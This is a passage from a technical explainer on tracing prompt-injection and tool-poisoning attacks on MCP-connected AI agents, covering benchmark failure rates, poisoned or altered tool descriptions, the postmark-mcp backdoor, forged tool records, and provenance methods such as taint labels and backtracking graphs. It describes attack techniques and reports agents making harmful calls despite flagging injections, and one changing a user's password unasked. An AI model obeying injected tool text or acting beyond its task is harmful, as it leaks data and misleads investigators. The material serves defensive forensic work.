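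The model mattered far more than the framework. Amazon Nova Pro failed in 49.7% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Claude Fable 5 in 0.4%. The Fable 5 figure excludes runs in which the provider's content filter blocked the request. MCPTox's finding that more capable models were often more vulnerable no longer holds generally. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 1.9% of runs, compared with 14.5% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, while Mistral Large 3 failed in 43.7%, compared with 21.6% for the older Large 2.

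These runs also give a rough idea of how often the acting tool would mislead an investigator. All 742 requests that reached the attacker's server went through the legitimate server's web tools. In another 1,067 successful runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, so that server would appear in the log. The proportions depend on how the researchers wrote the scenarios, so they may not match those of real attacks.

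Models sometimes provide more direct evidence by explicitly mentioning the poisoned description when they refuse, as Claude Opus 4.8 did 223 times. If a company finds such a refusal in one employee's session, it can search for the same description in other employees' sessions. A model's warning about an injection doesn't prove that the attack failed, because in 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

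Other researchers have made the attacks harder to find. *MCP-ITP* (2026) presents a system that writes poisoned descriptions automatically, with a reported success rate of up to 84.2%. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes ShareLock, an attack that spreads its instructions over several descriptions, so an investigator who read them one at a time might not find anything wrong with any of them.

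### Looking for real cases

Evidence of poisoned descriptions outside the laboratory is thin. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, scanned the source code of 14,353, and found no tool poisoning. The paper calculates an upper limit on its prevalence of 0.027%, or about four servers.

That limit is probably too low. The scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions, which it recovered from only 4,238 code repositories. It relied on known patterns, so it would have missed disguised instructions, as Kraishan acknowledges. It also read published source code, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that servers in use may differ substantially from their registry entries.

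Earlier counts are higher. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports suspicious tool metadata in 18 servers across four other registries, but in five of these the descriptions seem to have been harmless and merely mentioned other tools. Much of the difference between counts probably comes from how poisoning was defined for each detector. Obvious poisoning seems to be rare in public listings, but a server built to attack one company may never be listed.

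In June 2026, Microsoft published an account of tool poisoning in a finance department. In it, someone updates an approved invoice-checking server so that one tool's description includes an instruction to attach a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to each request. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the summary goes to the attacker. Microsoft writes that these techniques were "observed in 2026" but gives no details of any affected organisation, so it is hard to tell how closely the scenario follows a real case.

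### Postmark-mcp was a different kind of attack

The attack in the best-documented malicious MCP server was in its code, not in a poisoned description. In 2025 someone unconnected to the email delivery company Postmark published postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised, and version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, also traces the change to version 1.0.16. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives the release date as September 17 and reports 1,643 downloads before npm removed the package.

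Emails reached an attacker in both the postmark-mcp attack and the shadowing experiment. But no text misled the model in the postmark-mcp case, and the evidence for the two cases is in different places. The entries for postmark-mcp are partly inferred from how the backdoor worked.

| Evidence | Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient in the agent's tool call | The attacker | The person the user chose |
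| Delivery record | Matches the call | Adds a blind copy to the attacker |
| Server at fault | A different one from the server that sent the email | The one that sent the email |
| Tool definitions | Contain the instruction | Probably unchanged in version 1.0.16 |
| Where to find the attacker's address | The tool list | The package's code |

In the postmark-mcp case, starting from the tool that acted would have led to the right server. An investigator who only compared tool descriptions would have found no difference and might have wrongly cleared the server.

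### Records that make tracing possible

A company can usually recover an old version of a repository file from Git, but tool definitions have no equivalent history. Kraishan examined 72,606 version records in the MCP registry and none included tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. Asking the server again may not work either. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of working remote servers in its sample fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in under three months. The agent's own software therefore has to save the tool definitions as evidence.

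| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The full tool list, as it entered the context | Which server supplied the payload, and its exact wording |
| A hash of each tool's complete definition | Which definitions changed between sessions |
| The server's address and version, and the time of loading | Where the definition came from and when it could first affect the agent |
| The user's approval, with the hash of what they approved | Whether the user agreed to this text or an earlier one |

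Hashes alone aren't enough, because they can show that a description changed but not how. They also need to cover the whole definition. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that attackers can put instructions in the descriptions of individual parameters. Shaikh and Montaruli placed instructions in annotations, an optional field about a tool's behaviour, and 24.3% of those attacks succeeded. A hash of only the main description would not change in either case. It is best to hash each tool separately, after putting its fields in a fixed order so that rearranging them doesn't change the hash.

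A tool's name doesn't reliably identify it, because two servers can offer tools with the same name, and the specification doesn't guarantee that servers' own names are unique either. Several frameworks also replace tool names with hashes in their transcripts, so Shaikh and Montaruli had to count some of the leaks from the malicious server's log, which a victim wouldn't have.

The protocol doesn't guarantee that clients will be notified of a change. Under the specification, a server should notify clients when its list of tools changes, but only those that have subscribed, and a malicious server can withhold the notification. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a new list with the previous one.

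Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that the protocol no longer keeps its own sessions, so the agent's software has to label each session itself. Clients can also reuse a saved tool list for as long as the server permits, which is five minutes in the specification's example. If a server changes a description at 10:00, an agent that loaded the list at 9:58 may still be using the old description at 10:02. The copy in the finished prompt shows which version the model received.

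### Dating a change with two lists

Suppose the company with the mail and currency servers saved these records. The shortened hashes below are invented.

| Tool | Approved April 20 | Session on May 4, 09:12 | Session on May 6, 14:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| send_email | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| search_mail | e406 | e406 | e406 |
| convert_currency | b83f | b83f | 2d90 |

The misdirected email went out at 14:41 on May 6. The hashes show that the definition of convert_currency changed between 09:12 on May 4 and 14:30 on May 6, and that the user approved the earlier text. The investigator can compare the two saved definitions and find the sentence about the relay address.

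Other employees' records might narrow the dates. If a colleague's session received 2d90 at 16:00 on May 5, the server was sending the new text by then. The investigator can also search for every session that loaded 2d90 and check the emails those sessions sent. Without the hashes, the company might have to check all its emails since April 20.

A changed hash doesn't show bad intent. *MCPEvol-Bench* reports that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest versions. Kraishan found that, among servers whose registry entries changed at all, the median server's first change came on the day it appeared. Comparing hashes therefore gives the investigator a short list of definitions to read, and the rest of the evidence has to come from their wording. An unchanged hash doesn't clear a tool either, because its description may already have been poisoned when the user approved it.

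### What signatures, pins and scans can show

If a publisher signs a tool definition with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that one such signing proposal, ETDI, wouldn't stop a properly registered tool from hiding a payload in invisible characters. A valid signature on a poisoned description would still help an investigator by linking the text to the publisher's key and making it harder for the publisher to claim that someone altered the text in transit. But the key may have been stolen, so the signature wouldn't prove that the publisher wrote the instruction.

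In 2025, Invariant Labs recommended pinning, in which the client stores a hash of the approved tool definition and stops or asks for approval again if the definition changes. If the client enforced the pin, its records show that the agent was using the text the user approved, which rules out a rug pull but not a description that was poisoned from the start. Pinning tool definitions probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, but pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have.

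Developers of agent software have been reluctant to take responsibility for this problem. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The team behind MCP's own software kit replied that users' protection against rug pulls is to review tool calls in the client, since the attacker controls any notification. The attacker does control the notification, but review can miss a shadowing attack, in which the user sees a call to a trusted email tool with one wrong address that may be off the edge of the window.

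Scanners search descriptions for suspicious text. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists several, including MCP-Scan from Invariant Labs, which examines a client's configuration and tool definitions before the agent runs. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that caught 20 of their 45 scenarios. It missed attacks written as policy statements, in other languages or in invisible characters, and attacks placed outside the description. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of which merely mentioned another tool from the same server.

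A clean result from a scanner like this is weak evidence that a description is harmless, and a flag may not mean much either. If 10 in 10,000 descriptions were poisoned, a scanner with these rates would catch about 4 of them and flag around 720 harmless ones. A flag is more likely to be right after an incident, when the investigator scans only the few dozen tools that one session loaded. Each result applies only to the text the scanner read, so an April scan of convert_currency wouldn't cover the description that arrived in May.

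### Different descriptions for different users

An investigator who connects to the server afterwards may receive a different tool list from the one the victim received. The specification lets a server vary its list according to the user's permissions. It forbids varying the list from one connection to the next, but an attacker has no reason to comply. A malicious server could send the poisoned text only to one company's accounts, or only to Cursor, since each request includes the client's name and version.

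As with a cloaked web page, the investigator can query the server using the victim's setup, here including the account and client version, but a harmless reply wouldn't rule out that the server sent the victim something harmful. Only a tool list saved at the time can show what the victim's agent received.

Comparing saved tool lists from several employees can expose a targeted attack. If two people with the same permissions received different descriptions of the same tool within a few minutes, the investigator should read both. The difference can be innocent. A large service may run on many machines, and the current protocol lets each request go to any of them, so during an upgrade one employee could get the old description and another the new one.

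## What taint labels and information-flow tracking can show

A saved email or tool list can show what text reached an agent, but not which later actions that text could have influenced. Some agent software tracks this possible influence as the agent runs by attaching a taint label to data from an untrusted source and copying the label onto anything the agent derives from that data.

Programmers have tracked taint in ordinary software for decades. In agents, taint tracking is mainly used to block harmful tool calls, a use known as information-flow control, so any help it gives an investigator is a by-product. The labels are much better at ruling out retrieved items as the source of a harmful action than at identifying which item caused it.

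### How labels combine

The simplest integrity label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with U ranked above T. When software combines pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the lowest label that ranks at least as high as each of them. So T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U. For example, a summary of a trusted report and an untrusted email is untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative version, in which the label is the set of people who could have written the data and the join of two labels is their union. If Ana or Ben could have edited one document, and Ben or Carla another, a text that draws on both has the label {Ana, Ben, Carla}. Confidentiality labels list the people who may read the data, and their join is the intersection.

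FIDES, the agent system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, checks the labels just before it runs a tool call. The decision to call the tool has one label, and each argument has its own. One policy allows a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if all of these labels are "trusted". Another allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The separate labels suit tracing well because the instruction for a call and the data in it can come from different sources, as with E2 and F1 in the invented log.

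### Why a model call spreads labels so widely

In an ordinary program, a tracker can trace a total to the two numbers it came from, but it can't trace a language model's output to particular parts of its input in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes separating the influence of different sources inside a model as an unsolved research problem.

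FIDES therefore cautiously labels the model's output with the join of the labels on everything in the context. For items labeled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the output's label is ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, even if most of the items had no effect on the output.

If the software applied the rule correctly, an item missing from the label was not in the context and could not have directly influenced the output. An item in the label could have influenced the output, but the label cannot show whether it did.

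Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that can produce narrower labels. It estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can have a narrower label because the model wrote it without the other messages. But the agent has to work this way from the start, because an investigator can't narrow the label on an old response by generating a new one.

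### The invented log with labels

Suppose the agent in the invented log had used labels that list the items it read. The table leaves out the user's request and the company's file index.

| Step | Tool call | Label on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read email E1 | E1 |
| 2 | Read email E2 | E1, E2 |
| 3 | Search for bank details | E1, E2 |
| 4 | Read file F1 | E1, E2, F1 |
| 5 | Create a calendar reminder | E1, E2, F1 |
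| 6 | Send an email | E1, E2, F1 |

The label at step 6 leaves three candidates and no way to choose among them. A two-value label would be even less useful. It would have changed to untrusted at step 1, because E1 came from outside the company, and stayed that way.

In an agent with one growing context, each call's label is a list of everything the agent has read so far, which an ordinary log also provides. Labels save an investigator work when the software withholds some items from some decisions, because the lists then differ from call to call.

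The company could shorten the list by treating its own files as trusted, which would remove F1. That would be correct here, but if an employee had pasted an attacker's text into a company file, the list would omit the source.

Labels on individual fields are more helpful because they could tie the recipient's address to E2 and the message body to F1. The investigator would then have a good reason to read E2 first, though the address alone wouldn't prove that E2 contained the instruction. In principle, E1 could have told the agent to send the records to whoever wrote the next email.

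Field labels are this precise only if the software copies the values from one tool to the next. If the model reads E2 and writes the address itself, the address inherits the label of the whole context, and the investigator again has three candidates.

### FIDES and the emails it hides

FIDES keeps labels from spreading by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The name, such as #read_emails_0.subject, includes the tool, a number and the field. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

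Some tasks require reading the text stored in a variable, and FIDES offers two ways to do it. The planner can send the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into a new variable. The planner can also inspect the variable, which puts the text in the planner's context and adds the text's label to everything the planner does from then on.

The planner could have the quarantined model write the summary of the supplier emails. The sentence about audit copies might distort that summary, but it wouldn't reach the model that can send email. If the planner inspected E2 instead, the log would include the inspection. If an investigator found that E2 was the only untrusted item the planner had inspected before step 6, there would be one candidate instead of three.

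FIDES would normally have blocked step 6 after such an inspection. It reports a blocked call in place of the tool's result, so a saved conversation would show what the agent had tried to do. The company can then look for the same attack in other employees' sessions, as it can after a model refuses.

A hidden email can still have a small influence. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and a company may let the planner act on that answer because it carries only one bit. Although the bit can't contain an attacker's address, it can determine whether the agent makes a call. An investigator should therefore include these answers among the possible causes of an action.

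The labels also depend on someone's judgement about which fields an attacker could control. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company has no such list of attacks to work from. In one banking task, the agent decided that a transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the user's password. The context stayed trusted because the amount counted as trusted data. But whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so labelling that field as trusted relies on an assumption about attackers that may be wrong.

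### CaMeL and the plan written in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further and fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A quarantined model extracts details such as dates or addresses from untrusted text, and the interpreter stores each one with a tag that records its sources and who may read it.

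The program is useful evidence because it shows which calls the system planned before an attacker's text could affect it. For the request in the invented log, the program would read the emails, extract the payment dates and create reminders. The request doesn't require sending an email, and nothing in E2 could add that step to the program.

If the user had also asked the agent to reply to a supplier, the program would contain a send call, and an attacker could try to change the recipient. The tag on the recipient's address would show whether the address came from E2, but not why the quarantined model picked it over a genuine one.

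Tags can also go missing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as error handling, make it hard to guarantee that the interpreter tracks every flow.

The records described below are inferred from the two designs. With either design, the company would have to save the labels, which may otherwise exist only while the agent is running.

| Question | FIDES | CaMeL |
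|---|---|---|
| What could have led to the call? | The context's label, and the inspections before the call | The program, written from the user's request |
| Where did an argument come from? | The variable's name and label | The value's tag |
| Did the system stop anything? | A policy failure in place of the tool's result | A policy failure when the interpreter tried the call |
| What remains unclear? | Which item mattered, if the planner inspected several | Why the quarantined model chose a particular value |

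Investigators are unlikely to find CaMeL's records in an agent that browses widely, because CaMeL uses a fixed plan, which doesn't suit that work. *Agent-Sentry* cites a benchmark of open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed.

A trusted label can also come from the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that can ask the user to vouch for an untrusted item. If the user agrees, Prudentia relabels the item as trusted. For an email that lists ten chores, the user gets one request instead of ten.

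It also means one mistaken click can erase the most useful label in the log. If a user vouched for E2 after seeing only its visible text, the hidden sentence would become trusted too. An investigator needs a record of the user's decision and the previous label, or E2 will appear to have been trusted from the start.

### NeuroTaint and three ways to influence an action

NeuroTaint, the tool by Cai and colleagues that detected far more attacks than it located, analyzes an agent's run afterward and doesn't block anything. It collects records while the agent runs, then searches them for paths from a source, such as a web search, to a sink, which is a sensitive call such as sending an email. It looks for three kinds of influence.

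In explicit content propagation, text from the source turns up in the sink's arguments, perhaps reworded. NeuroTaint runs up to four checks for this, starting with the cheapest:

1. It adds a unique code to the source when the agent reads it, then looks for that code in the sink.
2. It measures how much of the wording the two texts share.
3. It compares their meanings using embeddings.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, in case one bad paragraph sits in a long and harmless page.

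The added code gives strong evidence when it survives, but it also changes the text the model reads. A hash of the original web page would no longer match a hash of that text, so the investigator needs to know that NeuroTaint was running.

In implicit control influence, the source affects whether the agent makes a call, or which call it makes, without supplying any of the arguments. NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text in a copy of the history and has a judge model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. This prediction is weaker evidence than running the agent again.

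NeuroTaint runs the judge only if the four text checks find nothing. This order could be a problem in a case like step 6. If the company had listed its own files as a source, the finance records in the email would match F1. NeuroTaint would skip the judge because of that match alone, even if E2 had left no recognisable text in the call.

The third kind, asynchronous provenance reuse, covers influence that passes through stored memory. NeuroTaint saves the label with the stored text and restores it when the agent retrieves that text, perhaps days later. It then applies the same checks as before, so retrieving a tainted memory isn't enough to trigger a report.

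### Why NeuroTaint's high score is hard to compare

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, the source was supposed to influence the sink. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, and FIDES had 0.522. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported cases that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the tool reports. A perfect score is 1.

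| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows reported, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |

FIDES performed at about chance level on the benchmark, but it wasn't designed to determine whether untrusted text actually influenced a call. Costa and colleagues built it to stop dangerous calls before they happen, so the possibility of influence is reason enough to act. The benchmark counts that as an error if the text had no influence. Many of the harmless scenarios contain both a source and a sink, so a cautious system will raise alarms on them.

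On the basic version of InjecAgent, NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and FIDES 0.993. The task there is to determine whether the agent did something unsafe, which is closer to FIDES's purpose.

Some of the gap on TaintBench may also be due to how FIDES was connected to the frameworks. It reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 missed flows. FIDES also lost track of sources when a session ended, and TaintBench includes such cases by design.

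NeuroTaint's own score also needs caution. Its developers wrote the benchmark around the three kinds of influence it looks for, although they fixed the scenarios and answers before comparing the tools. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly weak model. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, probably in large part because the model refused to make the call. A refusal leaves no influence to find but still counts as a miss.

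NeuroTaint's pattern of errors is more useful to an investigator than its overall score. It found all 60 flows where the main evidence was the added code or shared wording, but missed 10 of the 85 that depended mostly on similar meaning. Most false alarms involved text on the same topic as the source, or facts the model could have produced without it. A match on a distinctive address is therefore much better evidence than a match on a general theme.

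### Labels that survive until the next session

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give an example of an attack spread over two days. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the software discarded its labels on Monday night, Tuesday's log shows a payment to an account number that came from the agent's memory.

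The SPA system stores each result with its label. Later planners see a description of the stored item but not its contents. When a tool needs the value, SPA retrieves it with its label. With these records, an investigator could trace the account number from Tuesday's payment back to Monday's invoice.

Stored labels are only useful as evidence if nobody has changed them. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that signs every entry. Each entry contains the text, its writer, the time, a trust level, a hash of the original data and a hash of the context at the time of writing. It also lists its parents, the earlier items that may have influenced it, and gives each a weight from 0 to 1.

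The system adds a fingerprint of each entry to an append-only log, so later changes are detectable. Deleting an entry adds a notice to the log and leaves the original fingerprint in place. An attacker who got the agent to delete a planted memory would leave evidence that the memory had existed.

The signature shows which registered writer produced the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show where the content came from. If an agent reads a malicious page and saves a summary of it, the summary has the agent's own valid signature. The investigator needs the list of parents to trace the summary back to the page.

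MemLineage calculates an entry's trust level from its parents, with higher numbers for less trustworthy data. A direct instruction from the user is 0 and an outside web page is 3. For an entry c with parents p, the rule is:

trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

Here w(p, c) is the parent's weight, τ is a threshold, and the term in brackets is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.3 and a note has two parents, a user's message with weight 0.8 and a web page with weight 0.6. The note gets level 3. If the web page's weight were 0.2, the note would get level 0, the same level as a user's instruction.

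The labels therefore depend on the weights. The simplest option gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which misses little but labels far too much. Another option uses a second model to estimate each item's influence, but an attacker may try to fool that model into giving a low score. If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted, though Ouyang and Hou note that a company can reverse this default.

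Repeated summarising makes the problem worse. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary. By the fifth summary it is about 0.22, so a rule with a threshold of 0.3 would drop the untrusted label. Ouyang and Hou scripted these weights and used no live model in their main test, so the results show how the rule behaves but not how well anyone can measure influence in practice.

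Even when the label is lost, the signed entry should still list the web page as a parent, so an investigator can find the page by following the parents and ignoring the trust level. The Copilot memory attack left no audit entry linking the planted memory to the Einstein biography, and a list of parents would have supplied that link.

### Counting untrusted steps

An attacker can also separate the payload from the action within one session by having one page send the agent to another. *Agent-Sentry* measures this separation as "untrusted hop depth", which traces one argument of a tool call back through the retrievals that supplied it. An untrusted retrieval has a depth of 1 plus the largest depth among its own arguments, and any other source has a depth of 0.

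Suppose a user asks an agent to email a supplier whose address isn't in the company's records. The agent searches the web using the user's words, opens a page from the results and copies an address from it. The search has a depth of 1. The page has a depth of 2 because its link came from the search, so the address copied from it also has a depth of 2.

An ordinary address lookup like the example above can have a depth of 2 or more, which *Agent-Sentry* describes as the signature of a laundered injection, meaning one that passed through several untrusted retrievals. One version of the system handles such lookups better by comparing the depth with the highest value in past harmless runs. In the invented log, the address came straight from E2 and has a depth of only 1, so a low depth doesn't show that an item is harmless either.

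The chain of retrievals helps an investigator more than the number does, because it gives the order in which to read them. But the chain tracks only the values in arguments. If a page leads the agent to open a file that the user already named, the chain traces the file's name to the user's request and omits the page.

The chain also relies on the agent's own account of its sources, which may be false. As a check, *Agent-Sentry* searches earlier untrusted results for the same value. This search can catch an agent that attributes an attacker's address to the user, but not one that does the same with an idea it paraphrased from an email.

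### When everything is untrusted

Enforcing labels that spread through the whole context makes agents much less useful. Costa and colleagues found that enforcing them on an ordinary agent cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the enforced rule forbids. FIDES hides text in variables, which let it complete 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks under the same kind of enforcement.

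Girrens and Wang report that label checks also reduced SPA's completion rate on AgentDojo, from 53.0% to 29.0%. Companies may well turn enforcement off because of such losses, but they could keep recording labels without blocking anything. The agent would then complete as many tasks as it did without the checks, and an investigator would still have the records.

Overly broad labels would still make those records less useful. If every call in a log is labeled untrusted, the label can't help an investigator choose where to look. A set of named sources is therefore better than a two-value label. Also recording when each source joined the set is better still, because the investigator could at least rule out items that arrived after the first suspicious call.

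Labels can also be too coarse within a single item. FIDES can label each field of a tool's result separately, but the body of an email is one field, so a payload gets the same label as the genuine text around it, and the investigator has to read the email to find the payload.

### Forged senders and tool records

Labels usually separate instructions from data, or one item from another. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack on a boundary within the data. A tool's result mixes facts the tool supplies, such as an email's sender, with text an outsider wrote, such as the email's body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the tool's format, so that the model mistakes part of it for facts from the tool.

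Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack in several forms. The body of one email contained what looked like a second email from someone the user trusted. On GitHub, a stranger's comment contained what looked like a maintainer's comment recommending a command. This could fool Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI into running the command when the user had asked for the maintainer's fix. In another form, a pull request's description contained a fake record of the agent having already checked the code.

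The imitation can be inexact, because a model may accept a quotation mark in a form that a conventional program would reject. In an AgentDojo test with GPT-5.2, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent with no added defences, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions.

Such an attack is hard to trace because there may be no suspicious instruction to find. The agent is doing what the user asked, but with false information about who said what. A checking model allowed 94 of the 108 forgeries and referred 14 to a human, but it identified the forged data as the reason in only one of those cases. Its other explanations would have misled an investigator.

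A label can still be right if the software attaches it outside the text. The email tool fetched one email from one sender, even if the model treats it as several. A label based on the tool's result would therefore tie the forged message to the attacker's email. If the model names the source instead, as in *Agent-Sentry*, it might name the trusted person the attacker impersonated.

However, the labels must stay attached to the data as it moves through the system. In CaMeL's normal version, 23.1% of the forgeries succeeded, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the software failed to copy the untrusted label onto it, so an investigator looking at that value would have seen no sign that it came from outside. Passing a harmless test email through the same version of the software and checking the label on the value that comes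 out would reveal a fault like this.

CaMeL's strict version stopped every forgery, but it completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

The best evidence that the code check was fake is the software's own list of the tool calls it ran. The model's context would appear to contain a call that fetched the code and a reassuring result, but the software's list would contain only the call that fetched the description. If a company saves its logs as one long piece of text, an investigator or a log-reading program could mistake the fake call for a real one, as the model did. The missing call is much easier to spot if the log stores each call as a separate record with an identifier the attacker can't predict.

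## Backtracking through agent logs and dependency graphs

A reliable list of tool calls shows what an agent did and in what order, but not which of the items it had read led to each call. An investigator can look for these links by starting at the harmful call and tracing backward through each step that led to it until they reach something from outside. Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins have used this method for more than twenty years, and several research tools from 2026 adapt it to agents. The best of these tools usually finds the right email or web page, at least in tests where the harmful call is already known.

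### Walking backwards from a suspicious file

In 2003 Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan built BackTracker, a tool that helps an administrator find out how an intruder got into a Linux machine. BackTracker logs system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to start another program or write to a file. After a break-in, it turns the log into a graph. The nodes are mostly files and processes (running programs), and an arrow between two nodes means that the first could have affected the second. For example, an arrow runs from a file to a process that reads it, and from a process to a file it writes to.

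The administrator chooses a starting point, such as an altered file. BackTracker then reads the log backward and adds to the graph only the events that could have affected something already in it.

| Time | Event | Does it enter the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Process C reads file 2 | No, because C had already written X |
| 6 | Process C writes file X | Yes |
| 5 | Process C reads file 1 | Yes, because C wrote X afterwards |
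| 2 | Process B writes file 2 | No, because nothing in the graph depends on file 2 |
| 1 | Process B writes file 1 | Yes, because C read file 1 afterwards |

The trail leads from X through process C and file 1 to process B, and the administrator can ignore file 2.

King and Chen left a machine exposed as bait, and an attacker broke into it. A day's log from the machine contained 1,204,166 events. Tracing backward from an altered login program reduced these to 9,825. A few filtering rules, such as leaving out files that no process had changed that day, reduced them further to 28, which showed that the attacker had come in through the web server.

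### Dependency explosion

Backtracking works less well when the trail passes through a long-running program. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who keeps an email program and the Firefox browser open. In 29 minutes the user visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails, one of which contains a malicious link. The user clicks the link, and Firefox downloads a program that gives an attacker access to the machine.

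Backtracking from that program leads directly to Firefox. From there, any of the 225 network connections in the graph could have delivered the file. An administrator who got past Firefox to the email program would still have to work out which of the 14 emails was responsible.

A long-running process takes in many inputs and produces many outputs, and the operating system's log doesn't show which input led to which output. A cautious tool therefore links every output to every earlier input, a problem called dependency explosion.

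The timing of events doesn't establish which connection led to the file either. Firefox passes file writes to a separate part of the program, which may perform them later. In this case, the connection closest in time to the file's appearance was to Google, and Firefox had used 21 harmless connections between opening the malicious page and writing the file.

Lee and colleagues noticed that long-running programs spend most of their time in loops that handle one event at a time, such as a request or a mouse click. All 94 programs they examined had this structure. Their tool, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate node and records when one pass hands data to another. In the Firefox case, this reduced the connections in the graph from 251 to 6 and left the malicious email as the only email on the trail.

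*MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single computer can still produce terabytes of logs a day, and that tracing through a busy process such as a command shell brings in thousands of unrelated files and programs. MINOS uses a team of language models to choose which links to follow. For each event, one model argues that it was malicious, another argues that it was innocent, and a third decides. Across 14 attack scenarios, MINOS found an average of 92% of the relevant events, but about a third of what it returned was irrelevant.

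### Why an agent's context has the same problem

BackTracker's rule implies that every item in an agent's context could have affected its next call. In the invented log, step 6 would have an arrow from everything the agent had read, so the graph wouldn't narrow the search any more than a taint label does.

BEEP's solution doesn't carry over well to agents. An agent also works in a loop, but each pass normally starts with everything from the earlier passes, so splitting the log by pass doesn't separate the inputs.

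*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of the same name. It builds a graph with an arrow from each item in the model's input to the call the model chose, and another from the call to the text it returned. ARGUS then narrows this overcrowded graph in two ways. When a new item arrives, a model splits it into spans of text and labels each one benign or anomalous. Before the agent does anything that changes the outside world, another model traces each argument of the call back to the spans that support it. If any of those spans is anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign spans alone would justify the call. It also checks the call against limits taken from the user's request.

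Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a note to the bill with an instruction to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. The genuine part of the bill supports paying the bill, but only the added note supports the service charge, so ARGUS should block that second payment.

The span labels could save an investigator time because they point to a sentence, whereas most methods identify only the email or page that contains it. But an "anomalous" label is weak evidence of an attack. ARGUS applies it to any text that lacks support from earlier trusted material, and Weng and colleagues found that many such spans were harmless.

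As a defence, ARGUS reduced the success rate of 320 attacks from 28.8% to 3.8%. The attacks were more realistic than most, because their payloads fitted the surrounding text. When the attack writers knew ARGUS's full design and could see how it had handled their earlier attempts, the rate rose only to 5.9%. Most of that increase came from attacks in which one agent passes instructions to another.

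### How AgentTracer narrows the search

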